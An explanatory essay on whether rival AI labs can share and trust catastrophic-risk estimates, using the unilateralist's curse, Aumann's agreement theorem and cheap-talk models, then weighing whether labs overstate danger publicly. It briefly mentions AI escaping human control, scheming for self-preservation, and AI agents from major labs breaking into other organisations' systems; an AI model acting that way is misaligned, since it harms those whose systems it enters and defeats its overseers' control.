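# Can competing AI labs know and trust each other's judgments of catastrophic risk?

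## What must a lab know about its rivals' beliefs before it can defer to them?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese developers, train the most capable general AI models. Many researchers, including some at these AI labs, think a future model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control, but they disagree about how likely that is. Each lab has its own test results and its own interpretation of them. A lab's risk judgment is what it actually believes about the chance and size of the harm, which may differ from what it says in public.

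A catastrophe at one lab would harm people everywhere, so a developer has good reason to care what its rivals believe. If four of five labs had studied a dangerous step and decided against it, the fifth would want to know before going ahead. But the labs also compete for customers and investors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the people building AI in America were converging on the view that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development.

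A simpler version of this problem leaves out competition and assumes everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, they take it too often, because the most optimistic actor decides. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier who expected little harm, did. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

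### Five labs and one bad idea

The model behind the curse is short. Suppose that N actors can each take some step, and that the step has a true value V*, its contribution to the common good, which is the same whoever takes it. Nobody knows V*. Each actor forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is no larger than x. If V* is negative, an actor correctly holds back only when its error is no larger than −V*, which has probability F(−V*). All N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

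1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose five labs can each launch a model that would do net harm, with V* = −1, and their errors follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A single lab will wrongly judge the model to be beneficial about 16% of the time. By the formula, the chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake is 1 − 0.841^5, or about 58%, and for ten labs it is 82%. The labs underestimate the model's value as often as they overestimate it, but the underestimates have no effect because a lab that holds back cannot stop the others.

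If the five labs instead report their estimates honestly and act on the average, their independent errors partly cancel. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, about 0.45, and is above zero only about 1.3% of the time. The labs get this lower error rate by sharing their estimates, without running any new tests.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one actor can spoil a joint effort. If a pause in development holds only while every lab observes it, the lab that values the pause least decides whether it lasts.

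### The case for leaving the curse alone

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics but argued that institutions already manage the problem in much of life. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch the dangerous ones. Markets even depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. He considered the exceptions to be risks of rare but extreme disasters, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies, and he named future AI as all three. Rare disasters leave little data, so each actor relies on its own theoretical model and the estimates vary more. In the five-lab example, doubling the standard deviation of the errors to 2 raises the chance that someone launches from 58% to 84%, and even honest averaging then fails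 13% of the time.

Ten years later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) applied the idea directly to AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may determine the outcome. They also expect a race to promote secrecy, which would deny each lab the knowledge it needs to correct for the curse.

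Another objection, which Bostrom and his co-authors raised themselves, is that people who acted alone have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most of the colleagues who could have done the same presumably thought it wrong. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) conceded that their principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and called the implication embarrassing. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others to the list. It argues that loyalty, punishment of dissent and the difficulty of acting already restrain people too much, and that a general rule of conformity would only restrain them further.

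Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget the ones who failed. They also argue that the verdict on Ellsberg changes if the group includes the public and not just those with access to the documents. The curse may also have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference, in which case correcting for it makes sense wherever that deference has faded. The 2013 draft adds that centuries of bets on science may amount to one large bet that succeeded by luck.

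For AI labs the point about deference seems to me the strongest of these... 

because a company with investors and rivals feels more pressure to move first than to conform. Galileo and Ellsberg also fit the model poorly. As a commenter on the essay observed, the Church did not share Galileo's idea of the common good, and many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed.

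### What each remedy asks a lab to know

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which actors in such a situation become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to follow it. Under collective deliberation, the actors share data and reasoning in the hope of agreeing. Under what they call meta-rationality, each actor corrects its own estimate to allow for the others. Under moral deference, each keeps its own opinion but lets the group, or one member of it, decide. The table shows several versions applied to the five labs, again with V* = −1 and standard normal errors.

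| Rule | Chance of a harmful launch | What each lab must know |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Nothing about the others |
| One lab decides for all | 16% | Which lab decides |
| Each launches only above a raised threshold | 8% | The number of labs, the spread of values and errors, and that the others use the same rule |
| Majority vote | 3% | The others' honest votes |
| Act on the average | 1.3% | The others' honest estimates |

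The reasoning behind the raised threshold comes from auctions. A winning bidder learns that everybody else valued the item less, and a careful bidder allows for this beforehand by bidding lower. Similarly, a lab's decision to launch changes the outcome only if every other lab has held back, so the lab should estimate the launch's value assuming that its own estimate is the highest. If V* comes from a standard normal distribution, the best threshold is 0.54 for two labs, about 1 for four, and about 1.13 for five. The rule loses little value when the launch is a good idea, since with V* = +1 at least one of the five labs still goes ahead about 95% of the time.

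A lab can use this rule without communicating with its rivals, which makes the rule attractive to competitors who do not trust each other. But the lab must be confident about how its rivals behave. If one lab adopts the threshold while the other four keep acting on their raw estimates, the chance of a harmful launch falls only from 58% to about 51%.

The assumption of independent errors matters too. In the 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues noted that real actors probably have overlapping information and different starting assumptions, and probably don't know exactly how many other actors there are. Labs that read the same research and run similar tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among five of them may be much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent labs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that someone launches drops to about 41%, but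 the failure rate of honest averaging climbs from 1.3% to about 10%.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the auction reasoning. If everyone follows their own impression, a rational altruist who likes the idea should still hold back, because their choice matters only if everyone else has judged the idea bad. But if everyone holds back for that reason, their inaction reveals nothing about their impressions, and acting looks sensible again. The post's solution is to act only some of the time. Suppose there are 15 actors whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and who consider acting on a bad idea as bad as missing a good one. Each actor with a favourable impression should then act with a probability of about 15%. The post's formulas give a 43% chance that somebody takes a harmful step, compared with 99% if the actors simply follow their impressions.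 A majority vote, which requires them to communicate, would lower the chance to about 2%.

Moral deference demands less reasoning. Bostrom and his co-authors joke that the tallest person could decide for everyone, which removes the curse but leaves the group exposed to one person's errors. They take three norms more seriously:

1. Defer to existing laws or customs, if doing so would lift the curse.
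2. Promote a majority vote among those able to take the step, and abide by it.
3. Act only if you judge that such a vote would go in favour.

The first norm works poorly across borders, where the most permissive country can become the new unilateralist. Joint procedures have a precedent. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and it held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975. The third norm needs no meeting, but a lab must guess its rivals' views accurately. If the guesses are perfect, the chance is 3%, the same as with a real vote. A lab that assumes its rivals see things as it does will imagine a majority for whatever it already wanted, and if all five labs do this, the chance returns to 58%. Bostrom and his co-authors expect the norm to help somewhat even with poor guesses, provided that the optimists realise they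 are optimists.

A vote among those now able to launch also leaves out organisations that could have built dangerous models but chose not to because they thought it a bad idea. This biases the result towards launching.

### Numbers, evidence and trust

In the model, labs would do best by sharing all their data and reasoning, if the data are honestly reported and reasonably complete. In practice, sharing everything is slow, some evidence is dangerous to spread, and people who have seen all the same facts often still disagree. Exchanging only conclusions would be more convenient, if that worked.

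A theorem suggests that labs could defer to each other's judgments. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence, must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. Posteriors are the probabilities they assign after seeing their separate evidence. Common knowledge is a strong condition because it requires that both people know the posteriors, that each knows the other knows them, and so on without end. From this result, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), concluded that another person's opinion can be a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

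The proof is short. If it is common knowledge that lab 1 puts the chance of disaster at q1 and lab 2 puts it at q2, there is a set of possible situations throughout which the labs would give those figures. Since lab 1 would give q1 throughout the set, the chance of disaster across the whole set is q1. The same reasoning for lab 2 gives q2. The set has only one probability of disaster, so q1 = q2.

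Two labs can know each other's estimates of the chance of disaster and still disagree, as an example adapted from Aumann shows. There are four equally likely situations, and disaster occurs in the first and fourth. Lab 1 can tell only whether it is in one of the first two or one of the last two. Lab 2 can tell only whether it is in the fourth. If the labs are in the first situation, lab 1 puts the chance of disaster at 1/2 and lab 2 puts it at 1/3. Each knows the other's estimate, but they still disagree because lab 2 cannot rule out the third situation, in which lab 1 would not know whether lab 2's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

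The labs could reach agreement by telling each other their estimates. When lab 2 announces 1/3, both can openly rule out the fourth situation. If lab 1 then repeats 1/2, lab 2 can also rule out the third, because lab 1 would now say 0 in that situation, and lab 2 moves to 1/2. Every step depends on lab 2 believing what lab 1 says. Aumann wrote that posteriors become common knowledge if the two people tell each other their figures and "trust each other".

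His other example involves a coin of unknown bias. One person sees three heads and a tail, the other sees one head and three tails, and neither knows how many tosses the other saw. They report a 2/3 and a 1/3 chance of heads on the next toss, the same figures they would have reported if the first had seen a single head and the second a single tail. Similarly, a rival's announcement of a 10% risk may rest on a year of experiments or on a hunch. If both people keep revising and reporting their estimates, the theorem guarantees that the estimates will end up equal, but only if both people began with the same priors, including priors about how much evidence the other was likely to have.

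Shared priors are a strong assumption for a technology with no track record. Aumann also allowed that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias, and he relayed the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people disregard unpleasant information. A lab could easily suspect this of a rival whose revenue depends on the next launch. Bostrom and his co-authors conceded in 2016 that whatever makes data hard to share can also make it hard to turn each actor's honest posterior into common knowledge.

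### When labs want different things

The discussion so far assumes that all the labs seek the common good and differ only in their estimates of it. According to a footnote in the 2013 draft, self-interested actors can go wrong by overestimating what a step is worth to them, and also by taking a step that is good for them but bad for everyone else.

Better information solves only the first problem. If each of the five labs also has a private gain from launching, worth 1 on the same scale as V*, each launches whenever its estimate of V* is above −1. This happens half the time, so the chance that at least one lab launches is 97%. If the labs honestly average their estimates, the chance falls to 50%. With a private gain of 2, however, it is about 99% even with honest averaging. The labs are then hardly mistaken, since they know that the launch does net harm but each prefers it because of the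 private gain.

A lab's interests also distort what it reports. A lab that wants its rivals to slow down has a motive to exaggerate the danger, and one that fears regulation has a motive to play it down. Other labs must then work out what the speaker wants as well as what it knows, which is hard when the speaker gives up nothing by making a claim and no one can check it. A single distorted estimate can also shift an average or change the result of a close vote.

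Even honest labs with no private stake could agree on the risk and still disagree about whether to launch, because V* is a net value and the risk is only one part of it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligent AI could raise this to about 1,400. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone then raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the cut-off falls to about 33%. The calculation leaves out future generations. In the paper's later models, where waiting makes the launch safer, delay is better when the initial risk is high.

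In the economist Charles Jones's models, whether large gains in consumption justify a risk of extinction can depend on one assumption, how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already have plenty. If it loses value slowly (logarithmic utility), the gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or more), they justify only much smaller risks. Two labs that both put the risk at 30% could therefore make opposite choices, and combining their risk estimates would change neither decision.

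This limits what a lab can infer from a rival's launch. The rival may have found the risk small, or found it large and thought the benefits justified it, or cared mainly about its market share. Existing company policies still give weight to rivals' conduct. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicated in their safety frameworks that they consider the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. Under such policies, a company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weak ones. The principle of conformity would have a lab ask why its more cautious rivals held back, whereas these policies let it follow the least cautious one without knowing what that rival believed.

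## What can a statement that costs nothing tell a rival?

The most effective remedies for the unilateralist's curse need honest estimates from the other labs. Suppose one lab tells another how dangerous it thinks the next generation of models will be. The lab gives up nothing to make this statement and commits itself to nothing, and the rival can't verify it. Economists call such a message cheap talk. It can still give a rational rival some information if the two labs' interests overlap enough.

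The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given how the other behaves, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. The message can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

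### Why the rival cannot take an exact figure at face value

Suppose the level of risk, θ, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The lab knows θ, but its rival doesn't and must choose a level of caution, a, on the same scale. The rival's loss is (a − θ)², so it does best when a = θ. The lab wants the rival to be somewhat more cautious than that, and its own loss is (a − θ − b)². The lab's bias, b, is how much more caution it wants from the rival than is best for the rival. Both sides know b. The lab may want the extra caution for the public's sake or because a delay would help its own products, but the mathematics is the same either way.

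If b = 0.1 and the rival believes whatever figure it hears, a lab that knows the risk is 0.4 will report 0.5, because it wants caution of 0.5. If the rival learns to subtract 0.1, the lab will add 0.2. No such correction is stable, because if each report revealed the exact risk, the lab would gain by sending the report for a risk 0.1 higher.

Coarser messages can still be credible. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives a proof that starts with any two levels of caution that the lab can get the rival to choose by sending different messages. At some risk θ* the lab is indifferent between them, so its ideal, θ* + b, lies exactly halfway. The lab prefers the lower level when the risk is below θ* and the higher one when it is above. A rival that receives the message for the lower level can therefore infer that the risk is no higher than θ*, so the lower level cannot exceed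 θ*. That puts it at least b below the halfway point, and the two levels must be at least 2b apart. Only a limited number of such levels fit between 0 and 1, so the lab can credibly reveal only which of a limited number of intervals the risk falls in.

The lengths of the intervals follow from the same indifference. A rival that knows only that θ lies between two cutoffs chooses the midpoint. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are neighbouring cutoffs, a lab at t₂ must find the midpoints on either side equally good:

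t₂ + b = ½ [(t₁ + t₂)/2 + (t₂ + t₃)/2].

This simplifies to t₃ − t₂ = (t₂ − t₁) + 4b, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first has length w, then N intervals have a total length of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, a division into two intervals satisfies the condition (0.4 < 1), but a division into three does not (1.2 > 1). The two intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, so the lab can convey only whether the risk is below or above 0.3. The rival responds with caution of 0.15 or 0.65, respectively. Its expected squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing.

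| Sender's bias b | Most messages possible | Cutoffs | Rival's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

Once b reaches 0.25, even two intervals fail the condition and the lab can convey nothing.

The intervals are short at the bottom of the scale and long at the top. A lab that wants its rival to be more cautious can report a low risk fairly precisely, because the report works against what it wants, but its warnings are imprecise. With b = 0.1, it gives the same warning whether the risk is 0.35 or 0.95. The rival responds with caution of 0.65, which is too much for the lower risk and far too little for the higher one. If the lab instead wanted its rival to be less cautious by 0.1, the cutoff would move to 0.7,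 and warnings would be more precise than reports of low risk.

How the lab habitually uses a message matters more than its wording. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey of experiments also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, point out that every sender in the top interval might declare the highest possible value. Nearly all of them would be lying in the ordinary sense, but a receiver who knows the habit would still correctly learn that the true value is in the top interval.

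The lab is worse off because it lacks credibility. Its average loss is about 0.041 when it can send only two messages, and would be 0.010 if it could bind itself to report θ exactly. The two sides may also fail to communicate at all. If the rival ignores everything it hears, the lab has no reason to choose its words carefully, and then the rival is right to ignore them. This uninformative outcome is always an equilibrium. It might not last, though, because a lab that knew the risk was 0 would want to say so. With b = 0.1, that lab would most like the rival to choose 0.1, so it prefers 0 to the 0.5 that an uninformed rival chooses.

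More rounds of talk reduce the rival's error only slightly. Wolitzky describes a scheme by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan in which, for b = 0.1, the lab first says whether the risk is above 0.2. If the lab says it is, a lottery gives it a 5/9 chance to say whether the risk is also above 0.4. The uncertainty makes a low-risk lab less willing to exaggerate in the first round, but the rival's expected error falls only from 0.031 to 0.030. A trusted mediator who passes on garbled versions of the lab's messages cannot do better.

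The rival would gain much more by letting the lab set the rival's level of caution, up to a cap. With a bias of b = 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, the rival's expected error is 0.009. With b = 0.25 and a cap of 0.75, it is 0.042, half of what it would be without any information, even though talk is useless at that bias. This arrangement resembles moral deference, and the rival would have to agree to be bound by it.

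### Shared aims, opposed aims and fixed aims

If b = 0, the lab and its rival want the same thing and exact honesty is an equilibrium. They still need a shared vocabulary. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment in which senders and receivers had the same interests but could use only two messages, A and B, with no agreed meaning. They succeeded 48% of the time in the first round, no better than chance, and 95% of the time by the twentieth. Two labs that both refer to a "10% risk of catastrophe" may also need practice before they mean the same thing by it.

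When two labs' interests are directly opposed, so that anything that helps one hurts the other by the same amount, neither can learn anything useful from the other's cheap talk. A pure fight over market share comes close to this. Labs that would suffer in the same catastrophe share at least one interest, so they can usually learn something from each other's cheap talk.

A lab might also want the same response whatever the level of risk, for example that its rival stop training large models. If any statement made the rival more likely to stop, the lab would make it at every level of risk, so the statement would carry no information. This problem is separate from the size of the bias b. In the main model, a lab with a bias of 0.1 still wants a relaxed rival when the risk is low, and its honesty depends on that.

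Even a sender who wants the same outcome whatever the facts are can sometimes be believed when it compares two things. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take one, no matter which. The seller cannot credibly praise both, but can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A lab that always wants its rival to spend more on safety might also be believed when it says that one danger is worse than another. This may fail if the lab has even a slight preference about where the money goes, because that preference could determine what it says.

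### Speaking to a rival, investors and a government at once

Labs rarely speak only to a rival. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who addresses two listeners, either separately or together. The truth has two possible values, each listener chooses between two actions, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each listener.

For AI labs, the two values are high risk and low risk. The table gives invented figures for what the lab gains if a listener believes the truth instead of the opposite. The first figure in each pair applies when the risk is high and the second when it is low. The lab can be honest in a given setting only if neither figure is negative. When the lab speaks in public, each figure is the sum of the corresponding figures for the two listeners.

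| Case | One listener | The other listener | Both together, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided discipline | Government: +3, +3 | Rival: +1, −2 | +4, +1 (honest) |
| Mutual discipline | Investors: −1, +3 | Rival: +3, −1 | +2, +2 (honest) |
| Subversion | Government: +1, +1 | Rival: +3, −2 | +4, −1 (not honest) |

In the first row the lab would mislead its rival in private, but it values the government's trust enough to tell the truth when both are listening. In the second row it would always tell investors in private that the risk is low and its rival that the risk is high, so neither would believe it. Both can believe what it says in public, because its reasons to understate and overstate the risk offset each other. In the last row the lab would be honest with the government in private, but not when the rival is also listening. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of summit meetings,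 where leaders who negotiate in public may be tempted to posture.

A statement made to investors and rivals together may therefore deserve more trust than a private warning to either, but the lab may prefer not to make it. Suppose that, without any news, the rival would be cautious and the investors confident. With the figures in the second row, the lab then gets 3 by staying silent and 2 by telling the truth, whether the risk is high or low. For this reason, Farrell and Gibbons expect some speakers in this position to refuse to speak in public but willingly make meaningless statements in private.

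A laboratory test by Marco Battaglini and Uliana Makarov, which Blume and colleagues describe, supports the theory fairly well. Subjects played 18 rounds with one listener and 20 rounds with two. Adding a second listener made senders more honest in some cases and less honest in others, as the theory predicts.

A lab may also hear from several rivals at once. If two of them know θ, the listener can compare their reports and respond to any disagreement in a way that both dislike, which gives each a reason to tell the truth. This fails if the senders are sometimes mistaken and their biases are large. But Battaglini showed that when the question has more than one dimension, a listener can learn everything from two biased senders by relying on each only for the part where its interests match the listener's. A lab that sells cybersecurity products might be a poor guide to cyber risk and a good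 guide to biological risk, while another lab is the reverse. In experiments, listeners did learn more from two senders than from one, but senders exaggerated again when the shared interest lay along a combination of two dimensions rather than a single one.

### People tell more truth than they should

Economists have run many versions of the Crawford–Sobel game with paid volunteers. The most consistent result is that senders reveal more than the theory allows and receivers believe more than they should. But less information does get through as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge, as the theory predicts.

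In *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009), 60 Caltech students each played 45 rounds of a game. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a message, also a number from 1 to 5. The receiver then chose a number. Receivers earned most by matching the secret number. Senders earned most when the choice was higher than the secret number by a bias of 0, 1 or 2, which both players could work out. With a bias of 2, the messages should have carried no information, but the correlations between secret numbers, messages and choices were still around 0.3. Eye tracking also showed that senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could be a sign of guilt or of mental effort.

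Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment with 118 students in Taiwan. With no bias, nearly everyone was honest and nearly everyone was believed. With a bias of 2, the correlation between the secret number and the message was 0.39, and between the secret number and the receiver's choice it was 0.24, where the theory predicts 0 for both. But with a bias of 1, communication fell short of the best equilibrium, with a second correlation of 0.53 rather than 0.71.

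The receivers did not gain from the extra honesty. With a bias of 2, they earned 78.3 points a round on average, but they could have expected 80.8 if they had ignored every message and always chosen 3. Other experiments had similar results. In a market experiment by Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz, sellers who knew an asset's quality could describe it to buyers however they liked. The buyers trusted the optimistic descriptions too much and often paid more than the asset was worth.

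A popular explanation is that people differ in how many steps ahead they think. The simplest senders tell the truth. Senders who think one step ahead expect to be believed, so they add their bias to the true number. Those who think two steps ahead expect the receiver to discount the message, so they exaggerate further. Hsieh and Wang classified 14% of their senders as truthful, 39% as thinking one step ahead and 47% as thinking two steps ahead. This makes a message hard for the receiver to interpret, because the right correction depends on which kind of sender it came from.

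Vague language sometimes improves communication, as it did in Daniel Wood's version of the number game, where senders could say things like "1, 2 or 3". In another experiment, senders who had only precise words often overstated how good the situation was, but when vague words were available, they used those instead. Receivers could have worked out what the vague words meant, but they mostly failed to.

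It is hard to know how much of this applies to AI labs. The students in Taiwan earned about $29 each and played against strangers. A company's statements usually pass through lawyers and communications staff, who are paid to anticipate how listeners will react, so I expect fewer naive truth-tellers among them. But practice does not always remove the honesty. Blume and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which receivers in one game were still giving a certain type of sender its favourite response in the last five of 40 rounds, which no equilibrium of that game permits.

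### How well AI labs fit the model

The model fits the labs' basic situation. A lab knows things about danger that its rivals don't, it wants to influence what they do, and most of what its executives say about risk commits them to nothing. But in the model the rival knows the lab's bias, while in practice it may not even know whether the lab wants it to be more cautious or less. William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon tested a game in which two senders each had a private bias. The senders exaggerated, and receivers did well at first by averaging the two messages. Over 24 to 32 rounds, the exaggeration grew and communication broke down.

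The model also describes a single exchange, whereas the leading labs deal with each other for years. A lab caught lying may lose the others' trust, an effect that Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave out. Reputation should work well for claims that events soon test, such as a prediction that the next model will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. It works poorly for estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a lab announces a 10% risk for the coming year while believing it is 2%, and the year passes safely. An observer who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would now give the higher one a 48% chance, so the exaggeration would barely hurt the lab's credibility. If the catastrophe happens, the labs may have no later dealings in which a good reputation would help.

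Lying may hurt the liar in other ways, because people dislike it or because the law punishes it. Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani showed that if senders suffer more for bigger lies, an alert receiver can work out the truth by correcting for exaggeration, even when every sender exaggerates. Their result assumes a scale with no upper limit. Probabilities cannot go above 1, so I expect the most serious warnings to become indistinguishable from one another.

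No lab knows θ either, and a poorly informed lab has less to report and is less able to report it credibly. Suppose a lab's tests reveal the true risk half the time and otherwise return a random number, and the lab cannot tell which has happened. Its best estimate then always lies between 0.25 and 0.75. With squared losses, the earlier argument applies to this estimate in place of θ, but the intervals must fit into a range of 0.5 instead of 1. Talk therefore becomes useless at a bias of 0.125, half the previous limit. With a bias of 0.1, the lab can still send two messages, but they reduce the rival's expected error only from 0.083 to 0.078.

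The rival's own evidence has a similar effect. If both labs know that the rival's tests have already placed the risk between 0.5 and 1, only a range of 0.5 remains in dispute, and a lab with a bias of 0.2 can no longer credibly tell the rival anything about the risk. Before those tests, it could have said whether the risk was above or below 0.1. If the lab does not know what the rival has found, a false statement may contradict evidence the rival already holds. That possibility will deter the lab from lying only if losing the rival's trust would leave it worse off.

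## Do AI companies overstate or understate the danger in public?

An AI lab often can't tell which way its rivals' public statements are biased. Critics accuse the labs of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful, while some lab employees say executives play it down.

The argument spread well beyond the industry in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that leading researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Coxon insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", but several commentators replied that it worked as one anyway.

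### Who gains from a warning?

A public statement by a lab reaches at least seven audiences, and a warning can help or hurt the lab with each of them.

| Audience | How sounding worried can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | A dangerous technology sounds powerful | Danger suggests delays, regulation and lawsuits |
| Customers | The lab seems capable and careful | The product seems unreliable |
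| Recruits | Researchers who fear AI prefer a lab that shares the fear | Some will refuse to build something so dangerous |
| Regulators | New rules may burden rivals more | New rules may burden the lab itself |
| Rivals | They may slow down | They may hurry, if they hear that powerful AI is close |
| Courts | The lab can show that it warned people | Plaintiffs can quote the warning |
| The public | Many people already want AI to slow down | Alarm can grow into demands for a halt |

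AI companies appeal to investors mostly by sounding capable. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch by Andrew Ng of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists investor interest among the rewards of alarm, on the reasoning that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. But a lab can show investors what its models do without adding that they might kill everyone. A company about to sell shares probably benefits from sounding powerful and careful, but not from sounding as if it may have to stop development, which would probably hurt it.

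Customers have less reason to welcome a warning, because a model that might escape human control might also disobey the business that pays for it. The industry's paid advertising is consistent with this. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). In the commercials he describes, AI organises book clubs and writes children's fan letters.

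Recruits, by contrast, probably give labs a reason to stress the danger, at least labs that present themselves as the cautious ones. So does the American public. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The White House was much less receptive to warnings. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

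Whether a lab gains by overstating or understating the danger to regulators generally depends on the rule they are considering. A lab benefits from a licence that it can afford and its smaller competitors can't, but loses from a rule that delays its own next model. A lab that wants its rivals to slow down gains by sounding worried, but only if they believe it. Courts may punish a lab for either a damaging admission or a false reassurance, so its lawyers will often prefer it to say little.

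A rival therefore can't assume that a lab's public statements consistently overstate the danger or consistently understate it. The opposing pressures to do each might make the statements more honest, as in Farrell and Gibbons' case of mutual discipline, but only if they roughly cancel, which nobody outside the lab can easily tell.

### Alarm as a sales pitch

Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. A buyer may think that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can also handle routine work such as email. Richard Seymour makes a similar case from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that draws on hype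 and adds to it.

Neither writer accuses the people giving the warnings of lying. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real but calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who publicly supported him, mean what they say. He describes the fear as a justification for the business, on the reasoning that worse people will build the technology if conscientious people don't. A day later the same magazine, Jacobin, published a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which argues that the left should take the danger seriously even though the hype is real.

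Seymour also argues that the warnings are wrong. In his view, a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does, so it can't form a goal of self-preservation and scheme to protect it. Even if he is right, a lab could sincerely believe its warnings, so his argument doesn't help a rival find out whether it does.

Ng describes how sincere people might come to exaggerate. He has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. After a few steps in that direction, they keep going because they want to stay consistent. He names nobody and concedes that any one person's motives are hard to guess. But if the process is common, even honest executives could come to overstate the danger, so asking whether they are honest won't be enough.

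Other critics think the warnings distract from other problems. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of an apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, tells the Associated Press that talk of extinction pushes aside existing dangers, such as military systems that use AI to kill people. She says the companies would rather avoid discussing surveillance, warfare, hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centres.

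The hacking incidents fit this argument poorly. In the months before September, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, and anyone who warns about losing control of AI invites questions about those incidents. The argument fits data centres and surveillance better, but even there a warning may draw attention away from other harms unintentionally, so the effect is weak evidence of what the speaker believes.

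The accusation with the clearest financial motive is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Ng says that companies training large models have pushed governments to place heavy burdens on their competitors, including those that release models openly. He says openly that he strongly favours open source. He also points out that some people outside the labs gain from rules, such as founders of businesses that would help AI companies comply.

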